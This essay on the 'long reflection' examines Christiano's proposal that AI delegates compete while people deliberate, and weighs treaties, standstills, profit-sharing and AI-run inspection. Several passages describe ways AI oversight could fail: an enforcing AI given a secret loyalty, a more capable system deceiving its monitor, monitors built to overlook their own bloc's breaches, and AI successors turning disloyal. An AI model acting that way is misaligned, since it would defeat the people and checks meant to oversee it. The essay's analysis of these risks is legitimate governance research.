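People who need decades to think, but whose rivals will not wait, could have AI compete for them. Christiano proposed this in 2021 and called it decoupling. AI delegates would carry on the competition while people deliberate separately, so that competition does not shape their conclusions. For him, competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, while deliberation includes working out what one wants, learning about the world and resolving disagreements.

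Christiano worries that competition rewards people for adopting whatever ideas spread best and for handing decisions to whichever AI is available first. If they were only deliberating, they would adopt views they really believed and delegate only to an AI whose judgement they trusted more than their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob each lead a community. Decoupling would have four steps:

1. Each community gives an obedient AI the job of earning money, defending its people and gathering resources that will be useful whatever the people later decide. Christiano calls this "flexible influence".
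2. The AI systems become so much better at competing that Alice's and Bob's own efforts no longer matter, so they stop taking part.
3. The communities deliberate at whatever pace suits them, while their AI systems shield them from the contest.
4. Once a community knows what it wants, it tells its AI how to use what it has gathered.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of this division of labour in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children leave the work to the guard but direct it according to their own values. People might direct the future in the same way after their own labour is no longer competitive.

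Alice and Bob could instead agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking. Christiano treats this pause as the special case of decoupling in which deliberation ends before competition starts. He thinks it is harder to achieve because it would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that could later give one side an advantage. He doesn't dismiss the idea, but he wants a stopgap that people could use sooner.

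A community that decouples deliberation from competition still competes. Its economy can grow as fast as its AI allows while its citizens deliberate, so it need not fall behind by a factor of a hundred.

### Can a careful community match its rivals?

Decoupling works only if Alice's AI can gain influence as well as any rival's, even though Alice hasn't yet decided what the influence is for. Christiano set out this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. He was thinking of misaligned AI, but Alice needs the assumption to hold for a human rival with an obedient AI and fewer scruples.

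The name comes from mathematics. In some games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it first. In Alice's case, stealing a strategy means making money the same way her rival does and putting it in her own account.

Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor to make this plausible. Suppose careful people control 99% of the world's resources and a ruthless AI controls 1%. If the careful people split into 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, there are 100 equal contestants. Each can expect 1% of whatever they are competing for, so the careful groups together can expect 99%.

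Suppose Alice's community has 10 of the world's 100 units of resources, and everyone's resources grow 5% a year. After fifty years, the community has about 115 of 1,147 units, which is still 10%. But if protecting its people slows its growth to 4% a year, it has only about 71 of 1,103 units, or 6.4%.

| Cost of protecting Alice's people | Her share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 250 years |
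|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One percentage point of growth every year | 9.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| A fixed 0.1 units a year | 9.3% | 8.3% | 8.2% |

The last row may be more realistic if Alice protects the same number of people throughout. Her bill equals one percentage point of growth in the first year but becomes trivial relative to her wealth as she gets richer, and her share never falls below about 8.2%. The middle row is more realistic if her rivals also get richer and spend more on attacking her.

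Even perfect copying leaves Alice with only the share she started with, so decoupling only partly meets the second condition for insulation. Her conclusions would not depend on who was winning, but how much of the world she could apply them to would depend on who was ahead when the AI systems took over, and a country with very little AI would have a very small say.

### Where copying breaks down

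Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is really true, but he thinks it's close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people can't align AI at all, but most of the others could happen even with perfectly obedient systems.

Alice's AI has to keep her alive and sane, because it needs her to say what she wants. A rival who cared less about people could threaten to release a plague, and Alice could not threaten anything as frightening in return. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later would work as a last resort, though most people would hate it and he is almost certain it won't be necessary. A rival could also leave Alice unharmed and change what she wants. She could prevent this by cutting herself off from other people, but that would be a much greater sacrifice than living behind a wall, and nothing like the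 Renaissance that Ord had in mind.

People want comfort, leisure and good lives for their children as well as influence over the distant future, so they can lose influence to a rival who spends only on that. In one of Christiano's examples, a rival with 1% of the world's resources spends all of it on long-run influence while everyone else spends a tenth of theirs, and the rival ends up with nearly a tenth of the influence. He thinks this would mostly be a one-time loss, and that the majority could recover some of it by taxing people who save.

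Alice may also be unwilling to copy what works. Carlsmith points out that the most competitive strategy might involve lying, exploitation or a great deal of suffering. His most extreme rivals are "locusts", who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse to copy that, and couldn't persuade the locust to stop, because it has no other goal.

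How much this matters depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it is at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith admits it is slightly unfair to pick the most troublesome of all possible rivals. But he thinks competition favours people who start to value growth for its own sake, so something like a locust could develop gradually.

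A rival that doesn't stop to think is a more immediate problem for a reflection. Carlsmith lists less reflective and less cautious parties among those who might have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Another party may be willing to take risks because it has little to lose. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay, adds that small groups have less reason to help prevent human extinction but benefit just as much when larger groups make the effort.

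Undecided people may also find it harder to join forces. Two rivals who know exactly what they want can pool their resources under an agreement that gives each a fixed part of the result. Alice can't easily do this while her community is still working out what it would accept. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a large problem because he thinks people who want flexible resources already have reasonably good ways to cooperate.

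### When the careful side surrenders

Threats are especially hard to copy. If 99% of people hold one set of values, the other 1% could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't make the same threat, because it has much more to lose.

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai describes a game in which the careful side loses without a fight. At most one of two parties, A and B, can win. A gets 3 if it wins and 2 if B wins, because it likes much of what B would do. B gets 3 if it wins and nothing if A wins. If neither wins, both get nothing.

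A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, and the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

If B gets a turn, it presses the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A therefore expects 1.2 from passing, compared with 1.8 from pressing the button itself and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, and B wins everything without anyone taking a risk.

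A loses because it cares about what happens if B wins. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button, and both parties would face a 40% chance of ruin. Sympathy for the other side therefore makes the world safer in this game, but the sympathetic party loses. A long reflection is meant to make people consider one another's values seriously, so it could weaken their bargaining position.

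The game also shows why Taylor's argument can fail. Her argument holds only if the prize is fixed, so that anything one side loses goes to the other, but in this game both sides can lose. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Dai that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would mostly be over a fixed stock of long-run resources, with a few exceptions. One was vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy everything it reached.

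Dai thinks that settling space could waste much of the prize. In another of his examples, two parties each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what each has burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

Each does best by burning 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy equally, and each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to that split at the start, each would have had a whole galaxy.

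Copying works perfectly in this example, since neither party gains on the other. But their delegates destroy a quarter of all the resources while the people are still deciding how to use them. Greenblatt doubts that real settlers would burn nearly this much, because a small fraction of the available resources might be enough to launch a huge number of probes at close to maximum speed. He said he hadn't looked into this seriously and might be completely wrong.

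Dai also objects that an obedient AI that has to respect its user's ordinary mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. He gives the example of his own failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies. Christiano would avoid the problem by giving the AI a broad instruction to gather influence while keeping its user in control. Alice wouldn't have to think of each investment herself, but she would have to trust her AI to judge what counted as control.

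### How equal are the delegates?

Researchers can already test whether people with weaker AI delegates lose to people with stronger ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of the company's San Francisco employees in a week-long marketplace. The agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total for 69 people, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Some people had agents based on Opus, and others had agents based on Haiku, a weaker model. On average, sellers with Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less.

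These differences are a little over a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse, so a community could fall behind for some time before realizing it needed a better delegate. But this was a small experiment among colleagues, who had little reason to exploit one another.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated consumer markets, where buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than they would have with a strong one. Even a small loss matters if it recurs. If Alice's delegate lost 2% of her wealth to better bargainers every year, her 10% share would fall to about 3.6% after fifty years.

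People may also weaken their own side by supervising the AI that competes for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants in a negotiation could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own proposals did, but people who had an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Delegating gave better results mainly because people did not intervene, though the evidence that individuals gained was only suggestive.

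This supports Christiano's expectation that people would be wise to stop competing themselves. It also means that a community that checked its delegate's every move might lose ground to one that didn't, though the second community might learn much too late what its delegate had been doing.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies for unequal agents. Everyone could have access to a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials so that they dealt only with others of similar ability. Either might help shoppers, but a bloc can't choose to compete only with blocs that have equally good AI. Delay would make matters worse if *Agentic Inequality* (2025) is right that patterns in how people use agents become far harder to change once entrenched.

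### Why persuasion resists decoupling

Alice can leave earning money to her AI, but she has to talk to people herself. Other people know things she doesn't, and she may need to hear a view from someone who believes it before she can judge it fairly. But these conversations also give others a chance to mislead her, exploit her fears or leave out facts that weaken their case.

Manipulation can restart the race inside the deliberation. If Bob can manipulate Alice by becoming smarter than she is, he has a reason to improve his mind quickly, or to rely on an AI he doesn't fully trust. Alice then has to do the same to protect herself, even if she would rather change slowly. Christiano doesn't think intent alignment solves this problem, and the persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that AI would be very good at manipulation.

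Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, while their AI systems went on trading. But they would not learn from each other, and either might become hostile. Christiano suggests that they could rebuild trust by sharing details of their histories, or by living in new communities set up for the purpose. He also suggests agreeing early on rules against manipulation. Somebody would then have to decide which arguments counted as manipulative, and people would have reason to fight over that power. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doubts that anyone can completely separate competition from deliberation.

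Competition among AI advisers might protect people who can't avoid persuasion. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a user can do nearly as well with several biased AI advisers as with one perfectly aligned adviser. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's goal.

Suppose Alice cares equally about growth and nature. One adviser puts 80% of its weight on growth and another puts 30%. Weighting the first adviser's goals at 40% and the second's at 60% produces her balance, so the condition holds. If the advisers put 80% and 60% on growth, no weighted average of their goals can be as low as 50%, and their rivalry may not help her. Adding more advisers would not help either if every company that supplied them wanted the reflection to end soon.

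Any attempt at decoupling would also have political opponents. Limits on persuasion would hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising, and people whose opinions sound best in heated public argument. Those who simply want something from Earth to spread across the universe would also lose, because competition already pushes in that direction. Christiano expects people with such advantages to use them to prevent decoupling while they can. Even its natural supporters might split, since a pause would help some of them and continued competition through AI would help others.

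### Does competition keep people's thinking honest?

Perfect decoupling would make a community's resources independent of how well it thinks. Christiano finds this both attractive and frightening. For example, Alice might never consider what her resources are for. Bob's community might reason so badly that it reached insane conclusions and spent a fortune on them. A third community might be so careless that it eventually drove itself mad. Today, all three would probably lose influence to more careful people. Under decoupling, their AI systems would keep them rich, and everyone else could only wait for them to come to their senses.

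Dai's deeper worry is that human deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition. Today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment. They spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, he thinks standards might drift at random, as clothing fashions do, because people often express beliefs to show which group they belong to.

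Dai fears that bad deliberation could reduce the future's value by more than half, while Christiano guesses a loss of about 10% from easily avoided failures and 10% from harder ones. Christiano thinks competition might halve the loss from the easily avoided failures but would do little about most of the harder ones. On his figures, giving up the discipline of competition would mean losing about 5% of the future's value, which could be acceptable in exchange for decoupling. If Dai is right that competition made progress possible at all, the loss could be many times larger.

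Neither has direct evidence about the long run, and Dai says so. He points to what he saw in 2021. Personal attacks had become normal in local policy debates. People close to him were certain that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. One of them, whom he had considered sensible enough to trust with much of his money, feared for Dai's life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine.

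Christiano sees little evidence that societies go backwards permanently. In many of the scenarios where they do, he says, insecure property and threats of violence seem essential. Decoupling would ideally give everyone secure property and a high standard of living, which would weaken those causes.

Dai's examples show that intelligent people can go badly wrong, but they come from a world full of competition, so they are weak evidence that people would reason worse without it. Christiano's optimism has a similar weakness. Societies that recovered from bad ideas usually had rivals, and their recoveries don't show that a community with guaranteed wealth would recover too.

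People might still compete for status after their AI systems had taken over all other competition. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that much of human thought and speech is an effort to look clever, loyal or successful. Nobody has seen a society in which status no longer brings wealth or safety. People in such a society might argue more honestly, or they might lose interest in arguing.

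Christiano would keep some competition for its benefits. For example, countries could compete to be good places to live, but not in war. Communities could face temporary restrictions until they showed they could reason competently. A careful community could look for choices that would make it lose to its rivals in an open contest and ask whether it still endorsed them, though the communities that most need this test are probably the least likely to take it.

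### Could values and competition ever separate?

Decoupling may not last, because competition may keep selecting some values over others. The usual reply is that a sophisticated party can copy whatever works now and pursue its own values later. But Alice's AI must keep improving to stay competitive, and each version will help design the next, so she has to check that every version remains loyal to her. A rival who is happy for any powerful successor to inherit can skip that check, which could give the rival an advantage.

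One forum writer gives at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely for reasons of this kind. Many colonies and mercenaries have turned against the countries that sent them out. Some of those colonies became extremely influential and spread much of their parent country's culture even though it had lost control of them. A country that refused to found colonies until it could guarantee their loyalty might have had less influence on the world.

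Designers might avoid the problem by keeping an AI's goals in a separate component and upgrading everything else. The same writer doubts that this would work for anything like current systems, whose goals are not so cleanly separated. A world government might end the contest between blocs, but its own departments would still compete for influence. The writer still thinks that successors that grew out of human society might have some value of their own, and guesses that a future they controlled would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control.

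If people can solve intent alignment, Alice can build loyal successors, but she still has to spend time checking their loyalty. Suppose her rivals' resources double every ten months, and these checks add a month to each of her doublings. Her share of resources would fall from 10% to about 5% in ten years. The faster AI progresses, the sooner these checks become ruinous. She could keep her share if her rivals made the same checks, but they would have little reason to do so without an enforceable agreement.

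## What arrangements could hold the race back, and at what price?

An agreement that held Alice's rivals to the same loyalty checks would protect her share, but somebody would have to enforce it on parties with good reason to cheat. Decoupling lets the contest go on. Other arrangements try to slow it or lower its stakes:

- A dominant project or coalition gets ahead of everyone else and then waits.
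- Rivals sign a treaty that limits computing power or its uses, and inspect one another.
- Rivals sign a standstill agreement, under which nothing they gain during the reflection creates a right to keep it.
- Rivals promise in advance to share the gains, so that winning matters less.

### A winner that waits

A dominant project would build superintelligence first, use its lead to stop everyone else, and then take no irreversible step until people had finished deliberating. Outsiders could gain little by defying it, but its own leaders could gain almost everything by acting before the deliberation ended, and nobody outside could punish them.

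Enforcement would therefore have to come from inside the project. The project could build its AI to accept major orders only if, say, five separate institutions approved them, some of them foreign. Those institutions would have to stay independent for the whole reflection. An American project that waited fifty years would outlast six presidents even if each served two full terms, and any of them might try to replace the people whose approval the AI requires.

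The United States had a lead of this kind when it was the only country with atomic bombs, from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work and America would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed. America kept its bombs but didn't use force to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, so its monopoly lasted only until the Soviets caught up. An AI project that was equally reluctant to use force would likewise keep its lead only until a rival caught up.

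In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a US national project would carry a high risk of war, harmful lock-in and loss of control of the AI. They rate a worldwide halt to frontier AI as low risk for war and loss of control, and medium risk for lock-in. Solving alignment would mostly remove the danger of losing control, but the project would still carry a higher risk of war and lock-in than a halt. These ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt, but their reasoning is plausible because a project aimed at dominance will frighten its rivals before it succeeds.

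### A treaty with inspectors

Most proposed AI treaties limit computing power, because chips are easier to track than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the lowest cap would prohibit another training run of that size.

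Inspectors would have to watch the chips they knew about, follow new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could do the first two. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, rerun declared work and, as a last resort, cut off a building's electricity. New chips depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could halt production if they had to.

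Hidden chips are much harder to control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would still miss something like a million. Satellites can usually spot a data centre as powerful as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs large cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

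The ceiling affects how much a defector could do before inspectors caught it. The times below assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years | Very low from outside |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Low |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | High, unless somebody disguises it |
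| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | High, though disguise might still work |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP gives inspectors years to find a small facility, but it permits very powerful AI. Lowering the ceiling to 10²⁴ FLOP would permit only much weaker AI, but a data centre that looks like a hotel could exceed it in a month. The treaty with the lower ceiling would therefore require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the limit.

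Any ceiling on training compute also becomes less effective over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A fifty-year treaty would probably have to restrict research into better algorithms as well as compute, and that research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

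To see when inspections would deter cheating, suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a hidden project in any given year. A bloc gets 100 points for keeping the treaty, 300 if its secret project succeeds and nothing if inspectors catch it. The bloc then does better on average by cheating if its project has more than a one-in-three chance of escaping notice, as any project it can finish within 19 months would. Better AI would speed up such projects, so inspectors would have to get better at finding them just to deter as much cheating as before.

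The reward for cheating also depends on how much AI the treaty lets everyone else keep. A bloc with a million hidden chips has about 5% of the world's total if other parties openly run 19 million, but all the working AI if they have switched theirs off. As in Aschenbrenner's example of nuclear arms control, a treaty that let each bloc keep a large, monitored reserve might therefore be more stable than a complete ban.

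Some limits on how people use AI would be easier to enforce than others. Inspectors could hardly miss an economy growing 30% a year, and after one year it would be only 26% ahead of a rival growing 3%. Weapons design is easier to hide because it can run on the same chips as drug design. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether inspection is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other or what would happen after inspectors found a breach. Without an agreed response, finding a breach might give the other bloc a reason to race too.

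### The Antarctic standstill

A standstill agreement can let people act but remove the reward for acting. The Antarctic Treaty has done this since 1961. By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but they reserved the right to make claims later.

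In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed a treaty whose Article IV left the dispute unresolved. No country gave up a claim or accepted another's by signing. While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Governments have still acted as if possession might matter one day. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in January 1978, and a child was born at a Chilean base in 1984. Neither birth strengthens a claim under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, but both countries may have thought that a settled population would help them if the treaty ever ended.

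The Antarctic Treaty has probably held partly because its members had to give up so little. Countries with territorial claims kept them, and the superpowers kept each other from building military bases in Antarctica. Each country with a vote under the treaty can inspect any station at any time. Argentina and Britain both stayed in the treaty even while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

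The lack of money to be made in Antarctica probably mattered even more. The closest thing to a test came when governments began to think the continent might have oil and minerals worth extracting. They spent six years negotiating rules for mining and agreed on them in 1988. Australia and France then refused to ratify the rules, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining instead. The ban was a success for restraint, but nobody had to close a profitable mine. From 2048 any country with a vote can call for a review of the ban.

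If explorers had found a huge, cheap oil field on the Antarctic coast in 1958, governments would probably have refused to sign the Antarctic Treaty or excluded the oil from it. The United States similarly acted alone on seabed mining once a company was eager to start.

A standstill deters a company from building only if the project would lose money during the reflection. Suppose a space mine costs 150 to build, earns 100 during the reflection, and would be worth 1,000 afterwards to an owner with a secure title. A company that expects to keep the mine will build it. Under a standstill, the company would get no title and would lose 50, so it won't build. But if the mine earned 300 during the reflection, the company would build it even without a title.

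Antarctic bases earn almost nothing, so a rule about territorial claims removed much of the reason to expand. Such a rule would do less to restrain the building of solar collectors and robot factories, which could pay for themselves quickly and make their owner stronger. When the reflection ended, someone would have to take them back from what might then be the most powerful party on Earth. The parties would therefore need to control the gains from the start, perhaps by having jointly inspected AI run every collector and transfer it at the end of the reflection. A transfer could not bring back a distant probe, so a standstill would also have to ban a few acts outright.

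Space law already provides part of a standstill. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies by using or occupying them. But a 2015 American law lets US companies own the resources they extract from asteroids, so a company that could not own an asteroid could still turn all of it into collectors and own those.

### Sharing the winnings in advance

Rivals would have less reason to hurry if the winner had to share. The best-known proposal for this is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, which is over $1 trillion a year today. The expected cost to the company is low because it will probably never earn so much.

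A similar promise between states could change the two-bloc game. With no danger from AI, a bloc that deploys alone gets 30 and leaves its rival with −20, while each gets 10 if both wait. Suppose a lone deployer must give its rival a fixed share of its 50-point lead. If that share is above 40%, the lone deployer ends up with less than 10, so neither bloc gains by deploying while the other waits. A bloc that expected its rival to deploy would still do better by deploying too, unless the share were above half. But a share that large would leave the lone deployer with less than its rival, and few governments would agree to that.

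The winner could defect here by refusing to pay. A court can make a company pay unless the company has become stronger than the government that enforces the court's rulings. If the race is between two blocs, no comparable authority can make the winner pay. Each bloc could place assets under the other's control beforehand as collateral, but these would probably be worth far less than what the winner could keep by breaking its promise.

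Companies can also revise their promises. When OpenAI began taking investment for profit in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and promised anything above that to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit a shareholding instead, which may have been worth at least as much.

Sharing money would also leave the winner able to disarm its rival.

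### How the arrangements compare

The table judges each arrangement by the three conditions for insulation, assuming that it works as its designers intend.

| Arrangement | Nobody has to stop early | Conclusions don't depend on who is winning | People can still carry out the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant project | Yes, while its leaders will wait | No | Yes, while its leaders will allow it |
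| Verified treaty | Yes, if the blocs trust the inspections | Partly, because it preserves existing differences in power | For the acts it covers |
| Standstill | Partly, because parties can still race for possession | Yes, if others can recover the gains | For gains that others can recover |
| Shared gains | Partly, because a lead is worth less | Partly, because the laggard keeps some resources | No |

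Combining these arrangements looks more promising than relying on any one of them. Governments could ban the few irreversible acts, apply a standstill to profitable but reversible ones, and promise whoever is behind enough of the gains to make signing worthwhile.

A halt would leave chips idle and delay the benefits they might have produced, which Barnett and Scher count among its drawbacks. Someone with a disease that AI could have cured in ten years might die during a fifty-year wait. Exemptions for medical research would reduce this harm, but each one would also give a defector a place to hide weapons research.

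### Could AI enforce the agreement?

Obedient AI could do much of the inspecting. It could search satellite images, electricity records and shipping documents for an entire continent. It could also check a rival's secrets without revealing them. Inspectors could put an AI on a sealed computer inside the rival's laboratory, where it would read everything and report only whether the laboratory had kept the rules. The laboratory would then wipe the computer, erasing what the AI had learned, which can't be done with a human inspector.

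However, better analysis can't find evidence that isn't there. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an existing image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. If a small data centre looks exactly like an office from outside, a much better classifier might miss it too.

AI could also make other forms of inspection less effective. Scher and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would supplement technical checks with interviews, sting operations and whistleblowers, because building a data centre involves many researchers, technicians and suppliers. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because states will probably sign such a treaty only when many people are worried about AI. If engineers had solved alignment, fewer people would be worried, and if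 machines did most of the work, fewer would know about a secret project.

AI might also help rivals make promises they can't take back, through the kind of jointly inspected system that Alice and Bob would need. If such a system controlled both blocs' arsenals and refused any order that broke their treaty, a declining bloc would have less reason to attack first.

Both blocs would have to trust the enforcing AI, though. Solving intent alignment would let builders make AI that obeys them, but it would not necessarily let a rival check whom the AI obeys. One bloc's engineers might give the enforcer a secret loyalty or tamper with its chips. The enforcer would also have to be about as capable as any AI it policed, or a bloc could use a more capable system to deceive it. The blocs would therefore be giving enormous power to one of the most capable AI systems, under an arrangement that neither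 could cancel alone.

Each bloc could run its own monitor instead. Suppose each monitor independently detects 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of months. If either one can trigger a penalty, they detect 99% of breaches but also raise about 12 false alarms in fifty years, any of which could start a crisis. If both must agree, a false alarm becomes very unlikely, but they detect only 81% of breaches, and none if each bloc builds its monitor to overlook its own violations. Neutral countries could build a third monitor to settle disagreements, but only if they had good enough AI.

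### Would the restraint ever end?

Hanson thinks a long reflection would have to prevent far more than a few dramatic acts, because many small choices can add up within decades to social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. He says that coordination would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

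Ord wanted much less central control than this. In *The Precipice*, he guessed that humanity could best secure itself with the bare minimum of binding international rules. Another reply to Hanson is that a reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it prevented those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answers that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if people are willing to make any sacrifice to reverse it.

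The boundary is blurred, but a probe travelling at almost the speed of light is clearly on one side of it, and a treaty can ban such probes by name. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His objection is much stronger against trying to stop AI from gradually replacing people, because that change consists of millions of ordinary decisions. A treaty narrow enough to avoid a world government would probably not cover most of those decisions.

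The parties could guard against permanent rule by making the arrangement expire unless they renewed it every ten years. If each renewal vote had an 80% chance of passing, the arrangement would have a 41% chance of surviving the four votes needed to last fifty years. Blocs would also have a reason to prepare for a race before each vote. Making the arrangement easier to end protects people better from its rulers, but it also makes them less sure of having time to think.

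Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks how humanity could become safe enough to reflect without first deciding what the reflection is meant to decide. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would want to think very carefully before creating either. MacAskill imagined that the people reflecting might have enhanced their intelligence, but whether to do that is itself a question for the reflection. Stocker also doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests to finish the project. Extending lives so that people could see the end would raise the same difficulty as enhancing intelligence.

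Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty provides a partial answer, because it suspended the dispute over who owned Antarctica without settling it, so countries that disagreed completely could all sign. But the treaty did decide who would manage the continent in the meantime, since later members get a vote only if they do substantial research there. A reflection would also have to choose who took part. It could let people revise that choice later, although the first participants might not want to.

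Stocker also argues that the reflection would unravel. If people know that breaking it is selfishly rational, they will expect someone to break it, which gives them more reason to break it first. He concludes that everyone would know it had no chance of being completed. That conclusion is too strong if waiting is the best choice whenever others wait. This is the case in the two-bloc game at p = 0.2, where a bloc needs to be only 77% sure that its rival will wait.

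However, the number of parties matters a lot. Suppose a party will wait only if it has the same confidence that all the others will. With twenty others, each 98% reliable, the chance that they all wait is only 67%, so the party breaks the agreement. Stocker's argument is therefore a good reason to limit dangerous capabilities to a few parties, even though that makes it easier for those few to control the reflection.

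He thinks the best reply is that AI might finish the reflection in days. He cites estimates that a planet-sized computer could perform as many operations in a millionth of a second as all the human brains in history. But people would have to build the computer first, and they could make disastrous decisions in the meantime.

Another objection, close to Dai's worry about deliberation without competition, is that stagnation would make people worse at reasoning. Engineering encourages habits of careful thought that are also useful in philosophy. And if economic growth stopped, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they might use moral arguments mainly to demand a larger share. Stocker similarly thinks the strengths of great philosophy, as well as its weaknesses, may come from the pressures under which people wrote it.

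These are good arguments against stopping growth, but Ord wanted ordinary life to continue, and none of the four arrangements requires a static economy. Under a ceiling on AI, firms could still compete and engineers could still test their designs in practice. It is also unclear whether practical competition improves ethics, since a society can be good at building ships or winning wars and still be wrong about how to treat the people it defeats.

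Critics give the example of Japan, whose rulers restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries without obviously producing any great advance. Japanese mathematicians did make original discoveries in that time, so the example is mixed. How the isolation ended may matter more for a long reflection. In 1853 the United States sent warships that Japan could not match and demanded that it open its ports. Japan's rulers had kept competition out, but they couldn't stop other countries from getting stronger.

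Some critics would avoid stagnation by letting growth and space settlement continue during the reflection. But if people then concluded that humanity should have left the stars alone, they could not act on that conclusion.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The agreements governments reached in 2026 mostly concern accidents and loss of control, so many of their provisions would do little to restrain a party whose AI was safe.

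On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the one-page accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

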